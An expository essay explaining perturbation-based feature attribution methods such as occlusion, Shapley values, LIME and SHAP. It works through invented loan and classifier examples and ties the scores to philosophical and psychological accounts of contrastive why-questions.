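# Contrastive explanation in perturbation-based feature attribution

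## How attribution by changing the input works

Perturbation-based feature attribution methods explain single predictions of machine-learning models. They change parts of the input (each change is a perturbation), record how the model's output responds, and summarize the responses as one number per part. They require only the ability to run the model on chosen inputs, not access to its inner workings, so the same procedure works on a credit model and on an image classifier. Each number comes from comparing the original input with altered versions of it, so some researchers read the numbers as answers to a contrastive question: why did the model give this prediction rather than the one it gives for the altered inputs?

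Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x with n named features, x₁ to xₙ, and returns a number f(x), the prediction. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, f(x) is usually the probability of one class. An attribution is a score φᵢ that measures feature i's share in the prediction, or in a difference between two predictions.

In a linear model, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, we can read off βᵢxᵢ as the contribution of feature i, though Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this implicitly compares the feature's value with zero. A deep neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees has no such term, so we have to experiment on the model by changing its input.

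In this invented example, a bank uses a model far simpler than a real one to estimate the risk, in percentage points, that an applicant will default on a loan. The model uses three features: yearly income, payments missed in the past year, and debt as a share of yearly income. Risk starts at 5 points. An income below $40,000 adds 10. Having at least one missed payment, debt above 50%, or both adds 30 in total. One applicant earns $35,000, has missed two payments and has debt of 70%. The model's output is 5 + 10 + 30 = 45, so the bank, which rejects anyone above 20, turns the applicant down.

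### Occlusion: one feature at a time

The simplest method, occlusion, replaces one feature's value, keeps the others fixed, runs the model again and records the drop in output. The new value usually comes from a reference input r, an alternative input to compare with the explained one (many papers call it a baseline). Let r be an applicant with an income of $55,000, no missed payments and debt of 20%, for whom the model's output is 5. Replacing the explained applicant's income with this higher one lowers their risk from 45 to 35, so income scores 10.

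Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability that an image classifier gave the correct class for each position of the square. They wanted to know whether the network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face but not the ball made the probability of "pomeranian" fall sharply, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label.

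For the bank's applicant, occlusion works for income but fails for missed payments and debt. Setting missed payments to zero leaves the output at 45, because the debt still triggers the 30 points, so missed payments get a score of 0. Setting debt to 20% instead also changes nothing, because the missed payments trigger the same points, so debt gets a score of 0 too. An applicant who read these scores would conclude that income caused all of the risk, when two thirds of it comes from the rule about payments and debt.

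Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used the expression (1 OR 1) to show the problem with hiding one input value at a time. The answer is 1, and it is still 1 when the first value is hidden, so the first value looks irrelevant. The second value looks irrelevant for the same reason, which leaves nothing to account for the answer. They called this approach myopic and noted that the two general-purpose explanation methods they knew of both relied on it.

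The opposite error can also occur. If the bank's rule applied the 30 points only to applicants with both faults, correcting either fault would remove all 30. Occlusion would then give each fault a score of 30, and the two scores would add up to 60 points for an effect of 30.

### Composite inputs and the Shapley value

The cure is to change features in groups as well as singly. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, write z(x, r, S) for the composite input that takes the features in a set S from the explained input x and all the others from the reference r:

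z(x, r, S)ᵢ = xᵢ if i is in S, and rᵢ if it is not.

With S empty, the composite is r itself; with every feature in S, it is x. Occlusion runs the model only on x and on composites that differ from x in one feature. Three features allow eight composites:

| Features from the explained applicant (S) | Income | Missed payments | Debt | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (this is r) | $55,000 | 0 | 20% | 5 |
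| income | $35,000 | 0 | 20% | 15 |
| missed payments | $55,000 | 2 | 20% | 35 |
| debt | $55,000 | 0 | 70% | 35 |
| income, missed payments | $35,000 | 2 | 20% | 45 |
| income, debt | $35,000 | 0 | 70% | 45 |
| missed payments, debt | $55,000 | 2 | 70% | 35 |
| all (this is x) | $35,000 | 2 | 70% | 45 |

The best-known rule for turning such a table into one score per feature is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in cooperative game theory in 1953 (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). Chen and colleagues picture a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work, and ask how to pay each of them. Under Shapley's rule, each employee receives the amount by which profit rises when they arrive, averaged over all the orders in which the employees could arrive one at a time. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result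 as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

A model is not a game of this sort until someone decides what it means for a feature to be absent. Composite inputs supply one answer, which is that an absent feature takes the reference's value. Merrick and Taly accordingly define the worth of a set of features as v(S) = f(z(x, r, S)) − f(r), and the score of feature i becomes

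φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_O [ f(z(x, r, Preᵢ(O) ∪ {i})) − f(z(x, r, Preᵢ(O))) ].

Here O runs over all n! orders of the features, and Preᵢ(O) is the set of features that come before i in order O. For each order, the method starts from the reference, switches the features one by one to their values in the explained input, and records how much the output changes when feature i switches. The score for feature i is the average of these changes over all orders.

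Without income and the starting 5 points, the rule adds 30 if either fault, missed payments or debt, is present. Whichever feature is switched first raises the output from 0 to 30, and switching the other then changes nothing. Each feature goes first in one of the two orders, so its average contribution is (30 + 0)/2 = 15. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also found an even split for (1 OR 1). They compared the output of 1 with the average over all four possible inputs, 3/4, and each value received half of the 1/4 difference, or 1/8.

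With income included again, the three features can be switched in six orders. Income adds 10 in every order. Missed payments add 30 in the three orders where they come before debt and nothing in the other three. Likewise, debt adds 30 only when it comes before missed payments. Averaging over the six orders gives scores of 10 for income, 15 for missed payments and 15 for debt, whereas occlusion gave 10, 0 and 0.

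Under the stricter rule, where only both faults together add 30 points, whichever fault switches second adds the full 30, and the averages are again 15 and 15. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through this case as f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) with reference (0, 0), and find a score of ½ for each feature. The Shapley value therefore corrects both occlusion's undercounting and its overcounting, but it gives identical scores for "either is enough" and "both are needed", so someone who has only the scores cannot tell which rule the bank uses. The difference matters to the applicant, because paying down the debt takes 30 points off the risk if both faults are needed, but none if either is enough.

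Many papers write the Shapley value as a sum over sets S instead of orders, weighting each set by |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. This is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, so the two formulas agree. Either way, the exact calculation soon becomes slow, because n features make 2ⁿ composites, more than a million at n = 20. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed estimating the scores by sampling. One can draw orders at random and average over them, which gives an estimate that is unbiased and becomes more precise as the sample grows.

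### What the Shapley value guarantees

Arguments about these scores lean on a few properties, and most of them follow directly from the averaging formula.

The scores add up to the total difference, f(x) − f(r). In any one order, the steps lead from r to x, so the changes in output sum to f(x) − f(r), and averaging over orders preserves this sum. For the applicant, 10 + 15 + 15 = 40 = 45 − 5. Occlusion scores do not always add up to the total difference.

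A feature that the model does not use scores zero. If the bank also recorded shoe size and the model ignored it, switching shoe size would never change the output, regardless of the order in which the features were switched.

When a model is the sum of smaller models, a feature's score is the sum of its scores in those models. The bank's model is the sum of a constant, an income rule and a payments-and-debt rule, so the two-feature calculation above could be reused in the three-feature one. Likewise, for an ensemble that sums the outputs of many decision trees, one can score each tree separately and add the results.

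Shapley also required symmetry, meaning that two features that add the same amount to every group must get the same score, and proved that no other rule has all four properties. This uniqueness, which papers often cite as a reason to prefer Shapley-based scores, holds only for a given game. The user still has to define the game, including what replaces an absent feature. Merrick and Taly computed exact scores for four methods based on the theorem, using the same toy models, and got different scores for the same prediction.

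### LIME, SHAP and three choices

The two best-known attribution methods both run the model on altered inputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of them, LIME. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input being explained, then fits a simple surrogate model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The surrogate is usually a linear model with few terms, and its coefficients serve as the attributions.

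*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores each feature by its Shapley value. SHAP treats a feature as absent by averaging the model's output over values the feature might have taken. Lundberg and Lee also proved that a regression like LIME's returns Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights and no penalty for complexity. They named this procedure Kernel SHAP.

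Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 published methods, including occlusion, LIME and SHAP, all simulate the removal of features. Three choices define each method: how to remove features, which output to explain, and how to summarise the results. Covert and Lee's (2022) lecture slides, *Removal-based explanations*, illustrate this approach by comparing occlusion with the permutation test, which comes from work on random forests. A permutation test shuffles one feature's values across a whole dataset and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Both methods corrupt one feature at a time and measure the effect, but the permutation test describes the model's general performance, while occlusion describes a single prediction.

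| Method | How to remove features | Which output to explain | How to summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set them to a fixed value, such as zero | One prediction | Remove one feature at a time |
| Permutation test | Draw values from other cases | Loss over a dataset | Remove one feature at a time |
| LIME, for images | Set them to a default, such as grey | One prediction | Coefficients of a fitted additive model |
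| Kernel SHAP | Draw values from other cases | One prediction | Shapley value |

The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues combined them in different ways to build and compare more than 60 new methods. They favour the Shapley value for the summary, partly because removing features one at a time can give every feature in a correlated group a score near zero even when the group matters a great deal. The bank's problem is an example of this.

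The choice of output gets less attention, but it can change the scores just as much. Suppose the applicant wants an explanation of the rejection instead of the risk estimate. The output is now 1 for any risk above 20 and 0 otherwise. Low income alone raises the risk from 5 to 15, which is below the limit. With either the missed payments or the debt, the bank rejects the applicant whatever the income. Income therefore never changes the decision, so its Shapley score is 0, and missed payments and debt score ½ each. When the output was the risk estimate, income accounted for a quarter of the 40-point difference. Occlusion does even worse on the rejection, scoring all three features 0 because no single replacement brings the risk below 20.

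It is hard to choose how to remove a feature. Some methods retrain the model without it, but this means explaining one model by the behaviour of others. Some blur part of an image, but Covert and colleagues object that blurring does not fully remove anything, because a large shape such as a mountain remains visible. Most models cannot run with part of the input missing, so removing a feature means replacing it with another value, and the scores then depend on that value.

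## Why-questions with a contrast

In the bank example, income scored 10 points because the reference applicant earned $55,000. It would have scored zero if the reference applicant had earned $38,000, because the model treats all incomes below $40,000 alike. Everyday explanations depend on a comparison in much the same way. Philosophers worked out how in the 1980s, and researchers who call attributions contrastive draw on their work.

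*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of research on how people explain things to each other, gives the example of someone asking why Elizabeth opened a door. The questioner may want to know why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth, rather than Michael, opened it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to the first question, but a bad one if the questioner wanted to know why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot would explain that just as well.

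In a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", the philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil. The fact happened and the foil did not.

### Contrast classes

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to start with what such questions ask. He identified a why-question with three things:

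Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩.

Pₖ is the topic, the statement the questioner wants explained. X = {P₁, …, Pₖ, …} is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. For example, someone who asks "Why does the blood circulate?" may want a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or a function (it brings oxygen to the tissues).

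The same why-question can also have different contrast classes. If we ask why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, we assume that he ate some fruit, and it is enough to say that Eve offered him an apple. If we ask why he ate it rather than refusing it, we are asking about his motives.

Anyone who asks a why-question assumes that the topic is true and that everything else in the contrast class is false. Van Fraassen wrote that it makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, if they both have it. A good answer favours the topic over the alternatives. It can do this even if it lowers the topic's probability, as long as it lowers the probability of the alternatives more.

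Van Fraassen put few limits on the relevance relation R. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, note the standard complaint that he never specified what may count as one. His account therefore explains how a question gets its meaning much better than it explains which facts answer it. Lewis and Lipton both tried to fill this gap by appealing to causes.

### The Difference Condition

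*Causal Explanation* (Lewis, 1986) argues that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. That history is enormous. The causes of a car crash may include an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, but also the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. A contrast is one way to indicate which part of the history we want. Someone who asks "why P rather than Q?" wants information about the history of P that would not also have applied to the history of Q, had Q happened instead.

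Lewis used his own travels as an example. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it would have been a cause of visiting any of the other places, so it does not explain why he went to Melbourne rather than one of them.

One consequence is that pure chance events have no contrastive explanation. If an atom decays now rather than an hour later by chance, the same history would have led to either outcome. We can still describe that history in answer to a plain "why?".

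In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives a counterexample to this test. Suppose Monash and Oxford had both invited Lewis. Monash's invitation was a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it passes the test. But it does not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

Lipton proposed a different rule in 1990, the Difference Condition. Miller (2018) quotes it in *Contrastive Explanation*, which builds a formal model of such questions. Under this rule, a good answer names a cause of P that has no "corresponding event" among the things that led to Q not happening. An invitation from Oxford would correspond to the one from Monash, so the Monash invitation explains the choice only if Oxford sent none.

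The rule resembles a controlled experiment. John Stuart Mill's method of difference is a way to find causes by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not. If Smith has paresis and Jones does not, and the only relevant difference in their medical histories is that Smith had syphilis, then syphilis is a cause of Smith's paresis and also explains why Smith rather than Jones has the disease. If Jones had also had syphilis, Smith's syphilis would still be a cause of his paresis, but it would not explain why Smith rather than Jones has the disease.

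Comparisons like this work only if the two cases are alike in most respects. Lipton required the fact and the foil to have "a largely similar history, against which the differences stand out", and said that without one we do not know where to begin.

Similarity matters because the question holds fixed whatever the two cases share. Lipton's example is a famine in India in a year of drought, when the government had also failed to build up food reserves. If we ask why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, the lack of reserves is common to both cases, so the answer is the drought. If we ask why there was a famine in India rather than in other countries with a drought, the answer is the lack of reserves. Both answers are true, and both causes contributed to the famine. The questioner does not need to know what the similarities are, because choosing the foil holds them all fixed.

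Contrastive questions are also useful for repairs. A complete list of the causes of black smoke from a car would include many things the engine needs to run, and removing one of those might only stop the car. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally helps to find the fault.

The Difference Condition is incomplete, as Lipton admitted. He had no general definition of a "corresponding" event. The fact and the foil also almost always differ in several ways at once, and two loan applications can easily differ in every feature. Lipton did not say what to do when some of these differences work together and others counteract each other. A rule for dividing credit among them, such as the Shapley value, has to come from outside the condition.

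### Temple's objection

Someone who asks why P rather than Q already accepts that P happened and Q did not, so the question may only be "why P and not Q?". Temple (1988) argued along these lines in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, against two defenders of contrasts, van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel. Older theories took "Why P?" to be about the statement P alone. Temple held that these theories and the contrast theory, properly understood, interpret why-questions equivalently. If he was right, the foil adds another fact to be explained but does not change what counts as an explanation.

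Lipton considered one account of this, in which we explain P on its own and then point out that P ruled out Q. This account does not fit Smith and Jones, because Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from getting it too. It also fails when P does rule out Q. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, which suits Johnson and Williams but not Christie. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but it does not explain why Johnson won rather than Williams, even though Johnson's win ruled out a win by either of them.

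Explaining a conjunction also requires too much. Lewis's fondness for places with friends was one cause of his going to Monash, so it belongs in a full explanation of "he went to Monash and not to Oxford", but not in an explanation of why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Miller's review gives the example of a program that identifies arthropods. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", we need to cite only the animal's six legs. To explain the label without a foil, we would have to cite the wings, the eyes and everything else that makes something a beetle.

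These replies seem to me the stronger side of the argument when a why-question has a foil, because the foil changes which causes count.

The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber (2002), whose view Miller reports, deny that every why-question has a foil. They hold that people often ask plain questions out of curiosity, to learn how a fact fits into the world, and that a good answer to such a question traces an unbroken causal chain.

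### What people compare events with

Psychologists have studied where foils come from. The central idea of *Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986) is that people work out what would have been normal after an event, not before it. The event brings alternatives to mind, some remembered and some made up on the spot, and people judge it against these. The event seems abnormal when the alternatives come to mind easily.

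An event can therefore be surprising without being improbable. Someone who knows that Marty loved his aunt and readily shows his feelings may be surprised when he does not cry at her funeral, even if he rarely cries and nobody else there is crying.

On this theory, a person who asks why something happened implies that something else would have been normal. "Why not?" can be a proper reply because it denies that implication. An explanation must account for the contrast between the event and the more normal alternative, and a cause cannot be something that is also present in the alternative. We do not usually say that oxygen caused a fire, because we assume that oxygen would have been present without the fire too.

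Two people can seem to disagree about the cause of an event when they are answering different questions, because each compares the event with a different norm. Kahneman and Miller borrow a case from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, in which a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips, because she is comparing today with the many days when he had the ulcer but felt fine. His doctor blames the ulcer, because he is comparing this man with people who can eat parsnips safely.

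A 1981 experiment found the same thing with real explanations. When researchers asked why they had gone into nursing, student nurses tended to mention the merits of the profession, while graduate nurses more often mentioned their own qualities, such as liking people. The difference disappeared once the question included a foil. Most people in both groups talked about nursing when asked why they chose it rather than some other profession, but both groups talked mainly about themselves if the question was why they chose it when most of their friends did not.

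Miller's review brought this literature to AI researchers. He surveyed more than 250 social science publications, and the first of his four main findings is that people ask why P happened instead of some Q, rather than just why P happened.

Miller's review makes a good case that foils are common in everyday explanation and that changing the foil changes the answer. Its stronger claim, that people ask only for contrastive explanations, goes further than the evidence, and the review itself includes Van Bouwel and Weber's dissent. Miller was also writing about how people explain particular events to one another. He argues that users will find contrastive explanations of software more intuitive for the same reasons, but this is an inference that the review did not measure. A method that compares two inputs also may not give people the comparison they want, and Miller warns that extracting causes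 and showing them to someone is not yet explaining.

### Guessing an unstated foil

When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton said it was because that was where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how people avoid this mistake.

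They wrote 15 short stories, three versions each of five scenarios, and divided 200 people in the United States into four groups of about 50. One group read, for example, that Sally opened a window, saw the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and picked which of three foils the questioner had in mind. The other groups judged the corresponding alternatives without seeing a why-question. One said what could happen next, before learning the outcome, another said which alternative was closest to what happened, and the last said what could have happened instead.

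The last judgment, which the researchers call hindsight expectation, predicted the choice of foil best. Across the 45 alternatives, its correlation with foil choices was 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation. Hindsight expectation alone accounted for 67% of the variation in foil choices, and adding the other two judgments raised this only to 72%.

One version of the window story suggests that the outcome helps determine the foil. Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before readers learn the outcome, they might expect Frank to do something. Once they learn that Sally opened the window, they can infer that she also wanted to cool the room, and "rather than turning on the air conditioning" becomes the natural foil.

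This fits Kahneman and Miller's view that people construct the alternatives after the event. But the support is weaker than the correlation of 0.82 suggests, because the question "what could have happened instead?" nearly defines a foil. Hindsight and prior expectation also correlated with each other at 0.86, so the experiment could not separate them cleanly. In addition, participants chose foils from a short list instead of thinking of their own.

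Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same tasks to four language models, drawing 50 answers from each model for every question.

| | Stories where the most common foil matched people's (of 15) | Mismatch with people's choices (lower is closer) | Variation in foil choices that hindsight accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.86 (one half against the other) | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 1.65 | 31% |
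| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 1.75 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 2.10 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 2.63 | 3% |

With three options per story, random guessing would match people about five times in 15, so the smallest models did little or no better than chance. The two larger models often picked the same foil as people, but their choices were much less closely tied to their own judgments of what else could have happened. Mistral-7B was less likely to pick alternatives it judged close to the actual event, whereas people were more likely to pick such alternatives.

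The models date from 2025 or earlier and had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first, so newer systems may do better. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask a chatbot why-questions may need to state the foil.

### Contrasts between inputs and between outputs

When we explain a model's prediction, the foil can be of two kinds. Following Van Bouwel and Weber's classification, we can ask why an object has property P rather than property Q. We can also ask why one object has P while another has Q, or why the same object has P now but had Q earlier. Miller's formal paper similarly distinguishes "rather than" questions, about an alternative that did not happen, from "but" questions, about two things that both happened.

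An output contrast compares the output a model gave for an input with a foil, another output it might have given for the same input, as in "Why did this picture get the label 'beetle' rather than 'fly'?" Naik and Turán use output contrasts when they apply van Fraassen's scheme to machine learning, with the model's output as the topic and the other possible outputs as the rest of the contrast class. An input contrast compares two inputs and the outputs the model gave for each, as in "Why did this picture get the label 'beetle' while that one got 'spider'?"

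Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| | Beetle | Fly | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1, of a beetle | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Picture 2, of a spider | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

An input contrast on the beetle probability must explain the difference between the rows, 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. An output contrast between "beetle" and "fly" must explain a difference within the first row, 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. If the classifier uses the number of legs as a biologist would, the six legs in Picture 1 help explain the 0.60, because the spider has eight, but not the 0.45, because flies also have six.

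Ordinary questions often don't specify which kind of contrast is meant. When the bank's applicant asks "why was I rejected?", they may mean "rather than approved", an output contrast that involves no other applicant. Or they may be comparing themselves with a neighbour who earns $38,000 and has no missed payments and debt of 20%. The model predicts a risk of 15 for the neighbour, so the bank approves the neighbour's loan. Both applicants have low incomes, so the missed payments and the debt must account for the whole 30-point difference in risk.

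Lipton's condition fits input contrasts more easily than output contrasts. He noticed that it works well when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones, but is harder to apply when there is only one. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which it fell. Output contrasts have the same difficulty, since a model that always gives the same output for the same input never produces the foil for that input. Researchers avoid this problem by comparing the scores of two outputs on one input, as with language models, or by searching for a changed input that would produce the other output (a counterfactual explanation). For an input contrast, anyone who can run the model can run it on both inputs and see both outcomes.

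## The argument that attributions answer contrastive questions

The bank's applicant and the reference applicant are two separate inputs with two known outputs, which is the kind of comparison that Lipton's Difference Condition handles best. Merrick and Taly proposed reading Shapley scores as explanations of the contrast between two such cases. Written out step by step, the argument runs:

1. To score a feature, we need to know what the model's output would be without that feature's value.
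2. A fixed model needs a value for every feature, so another value has to take the place of the missing one. The reference input r supplies it.
3. The scores therefore divide the difference f(x) − f(r) among the features.
4. So the scores answer the question "why f(x) rather than f(r)?"

The first three steps are mostly arithmetic. The last is an interpretation, and most of the disagreement is about that.

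### From a missing value to a contrast

People often judge whether something caused an outcome by imagining the situation without it. Psychologists call this a subtractive counterfactual, and Covert and colleagues argue that explanation methods do the same when they remove a feature. They add that the causes identified this way are causes of the model's behaviour. For example, income influences the bank's risk estimate if a higher income lowers it. Whether low incomes cause people to default is a separate question, and much harder to answer from past records.

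The second step has exceptions. We can train a separate model for every set of features, or hide features at random during training so that a single model learns to predict without them. Covert and colleagues proved that, with perfect training, such a model's output for an incomplete input is the average prediction over all cases that agree with the known features. When no features are known, the output is the average prediction over the whole population. These methods therefore still involve a comparison, but with a population instead of a single reference.

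In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) treat the requirement that scores add up to f(x) − f(r) as part of the attribution problem, since the aim is to apportion the entire difference. Using a reference does not guarantee that the scores will do so. Occlusion uses one, yet its scores for the applicant add up to only 10 of the 40 points. Each occlusion score answers a smaller question, such as why the risk is 45 rather than what it would be if this applicant had the reference applicant's debt. The third step therefore needs the Shapley value, or some other rule whose scores add up to the whole difference.

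If x and r have the same value for a feature, switching that feature never changes the composite input, so its score is zero. If we compared the applicant with someone else who had also missed two payments, missed payments would score zero, however heavily the model penalised them. This fits the philosophy well. In Lipton's famine example, the lack of food reserves does not explain the famine when we compare India with its own past, because India lacked reserves then too.

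Germund Hesslow's work is a precedent for the last step. Miller credits him with the first crisp definition of contrastive explanation. Hesslow held that we explain "a difference between objects with regard to a certain property". His scheme has an object (a spider), a class of comparison objects (beetles), and a property that the object has and the others lack (having eight legs). The attribution version replaces the spider with x, the beetles with the references, and the property with the model's output.

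Strictly, this is an input contrast, whereas "rather than" suggests two outcomes that could not both happen. Lipton thought people use the phrase anyway because, when they ask why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, they often want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed healthy. They can't observe that, so they use Jones as a stand-in. Ideally, they would compare Smith with himself. With a model we can get closer to that comparison, because a composite input is the explained applicant with some values changed, and we can run the model on it.

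If the reference determines the question, then different methods with the same reference should at least answer the same question. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes this point about SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the reference r to the input x and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. The paper tested both methods on Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations with variables x, y and z. With the system's average state as the reference, both methods ranked the variable y well above the other two.

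Two methods can still answer the same question differently, because the reference determines the total to be divided among the features but not how to divide it. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂² at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. The difference to explain is 1. The Shapley value splits it equally, because neither feature has any effect without the other. Integrated Gradients gives ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂, because the output is twice as sensitive to x₂ along the line from the reference to the input.

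### Scores against many references

The argument so far has used Shapley calculations with one reference, which Merrick and Taly call single-reference games. SHAP, however, usually works with a sample of cases. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes the usual practice as giving equal weight to each case in a finite set, the background dataset. It is not obvious that scores computed this way answer any question about particular cases.

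Merrick and Taly show in Proposition 1 that a feature's score against a reference distribution is the average of its scores against the individual references, weighted by each reference's probability.

To prove it, let the references be r⁽¹⁾, …, r⁽ᵐ⁾, with probabilities p₁, …, pₘ that add up to 1. The game for the whole distribution D averages the output over references, both for the composite inputs and for the starting point:

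v_D(S) = Σₖ pₖ f(z(x, r⁽ᵏ⁾, S)) − Σₖ pₖ f(r⁽ᵏ⁾).

Collecting the two terms that belong to each reference gives

v_D(S) = Σₖ pₖ [ f(z(x, r⁽ᵏ⁾, S)) − f(r⁽ᵏ⁾) ] = Σₖ pₖ vₖ(S),

where vₖ is the single-reference game for r⁽ᵏ⁾. So the worth of every set of features in the large game is the average of its worth in the small games. Now put this into the Shapley formula, which averages over the n! orders O of the features:

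φᵢ(v_D) = (1/n!) Σ_O [ v_D(Preᵢ(O) ∪ {i}) − v_D(Preᵢ(O)) ]

= Σₖ pₖ (1/n!) Σ_O [ vₖ(Preᵢ(O) ∪ {i}) − vₖ(Preᵢ(O)) ]

= Σₖ pₖ φᵢ(vₖ).

The second line only swaps two finite sums, and the last line applies the Shapley formula to each small game. For a continuous distribution, an expected value replaces the sum over k and the steps are the same.

The proof applies to any scoring rule that adds and subtracts the worths of sets with fixed weights, not only the Shapley value, so occlusion scores decompose in the same way. It does require the probabilities pₖ to be the same for every S. Conditional expectations don't meet this requirement, because which cases count depends on which features we keep.

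Sundararajan and Najmi get the same result by definition. They use the name Baseline Shapley for scores computed against a single reference, and define Random Baseline Shapley as the expected value of those scores over randomly drawn references.

### One product, two references

The product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ is a simple example. At the input (1, 1), its output is 1, and each feature scores ½ against the reference (0, 0), as under the bank's stricter rule.

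If the reference is instead (1, 0), its output is also 0, so the difference to explain is still 1. But the first feature already has the value 1 in the reference, so switching it does nothing in either order. Switching the second feature raises the output from 0 to 1 in both orders, so the scores are 0 and 1. Sarpong and Commey use this example with Integrated Gradients, which gives the same two pairs of scores, and conclude that both pairs are valid because they answer different comparison questions.

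If each reference has probability ½, Proposition 1 predicts scores of (½ + 0)/2 = ¼ for the first feature and (½ + 1)/2 = ¾ for the second. We can check this without the proposition by working out the mixed game directly:

| Features from the explained input (S) | Output with reference (0, 0) | Output with reference (1, 0) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second | 0 | 1 | ½ |
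| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the average column, the first feature adds 0 when it switches first and 1 − ½ = ½ when it switches second, for an average of ¼. The second feature adds ½ when it switches first and 1 when it switches second, for an average of ¾. Both averages match the prediction.

The example also shows that the fourth step is loosely worded. Both references have an output of 0, so "why f(x) rather than f(r)?" becomes "why 1 rather than 0?" in both cases, yet the scores differ. Since the two outputs are not enough to identify the question, the foil has to be a particular input together with its output. A fuller version would be "why does x get 1 when (1, 0) gets 0?"

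We also have to average the scores, not the references. Suppose the references are (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally likely. The second is the same as the explained input and gives scores of zero, so the average score is ¼ for each feature. If we used the average reference (½, ½) instead, the model's output there would be ¼, the difference to explain would be ¾, and each feature would score ⅜.

Averaging can also hide a feature's effect, because positive and negative scores can cancel. The first feature scores 1 against the reference (0, 1) and −1 against (2, 1), whose output is 2. If the two references are equally likely, its average score is zero, although it accounts for the entire difference in both comparisons. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at how the scores are spread across references before relying on their mean.

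### An average that nobody gets

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, accept that we can phrase Shapley scores as contrastive statements, but doubt that anyone wants these contrasts. When the baseline is a population, the scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the average prediction E[f(X)], so the foil is the average prediction. There may be no possible input with that prediction, and then nobody who understood the situation would have expected it.

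For example, the bank's model can only output 5, 15, 35 or 45. Suppose half of the bank's past applicants are like the reference applicant, with a risk of 5, and the other half are like the explained applicant, with a risk of 45. The average is 25, which the model cannot give anyone, so "Why 45 rather than 25?" is an odd question.

Proposition 1 provides the best reply. The scores are averages of answers to questions about individual applicants, each of whom has a possible output. Compared with an applicant at 5, the scores for income, missed payments and debt are 10, 15 and 15. Compared with an applicant at 45 who has the same values, they are all zero. The averages are 5, 7.5 and 7.5, which add up to the 20 points between 25 and 45. Kumar and colleagues grant that anyone who specifies a reference distribution can read the scores this way, though they think the composite inputs this reading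 requires cause other problems.

Covert and colleagues give a second reason to tolerate the average, taken from Kahneman and Miller. A norm summarises many cases, so it need not match any one of them. But Kahneman and Miller's theory describes how people form norms and does not specify which cases to average.

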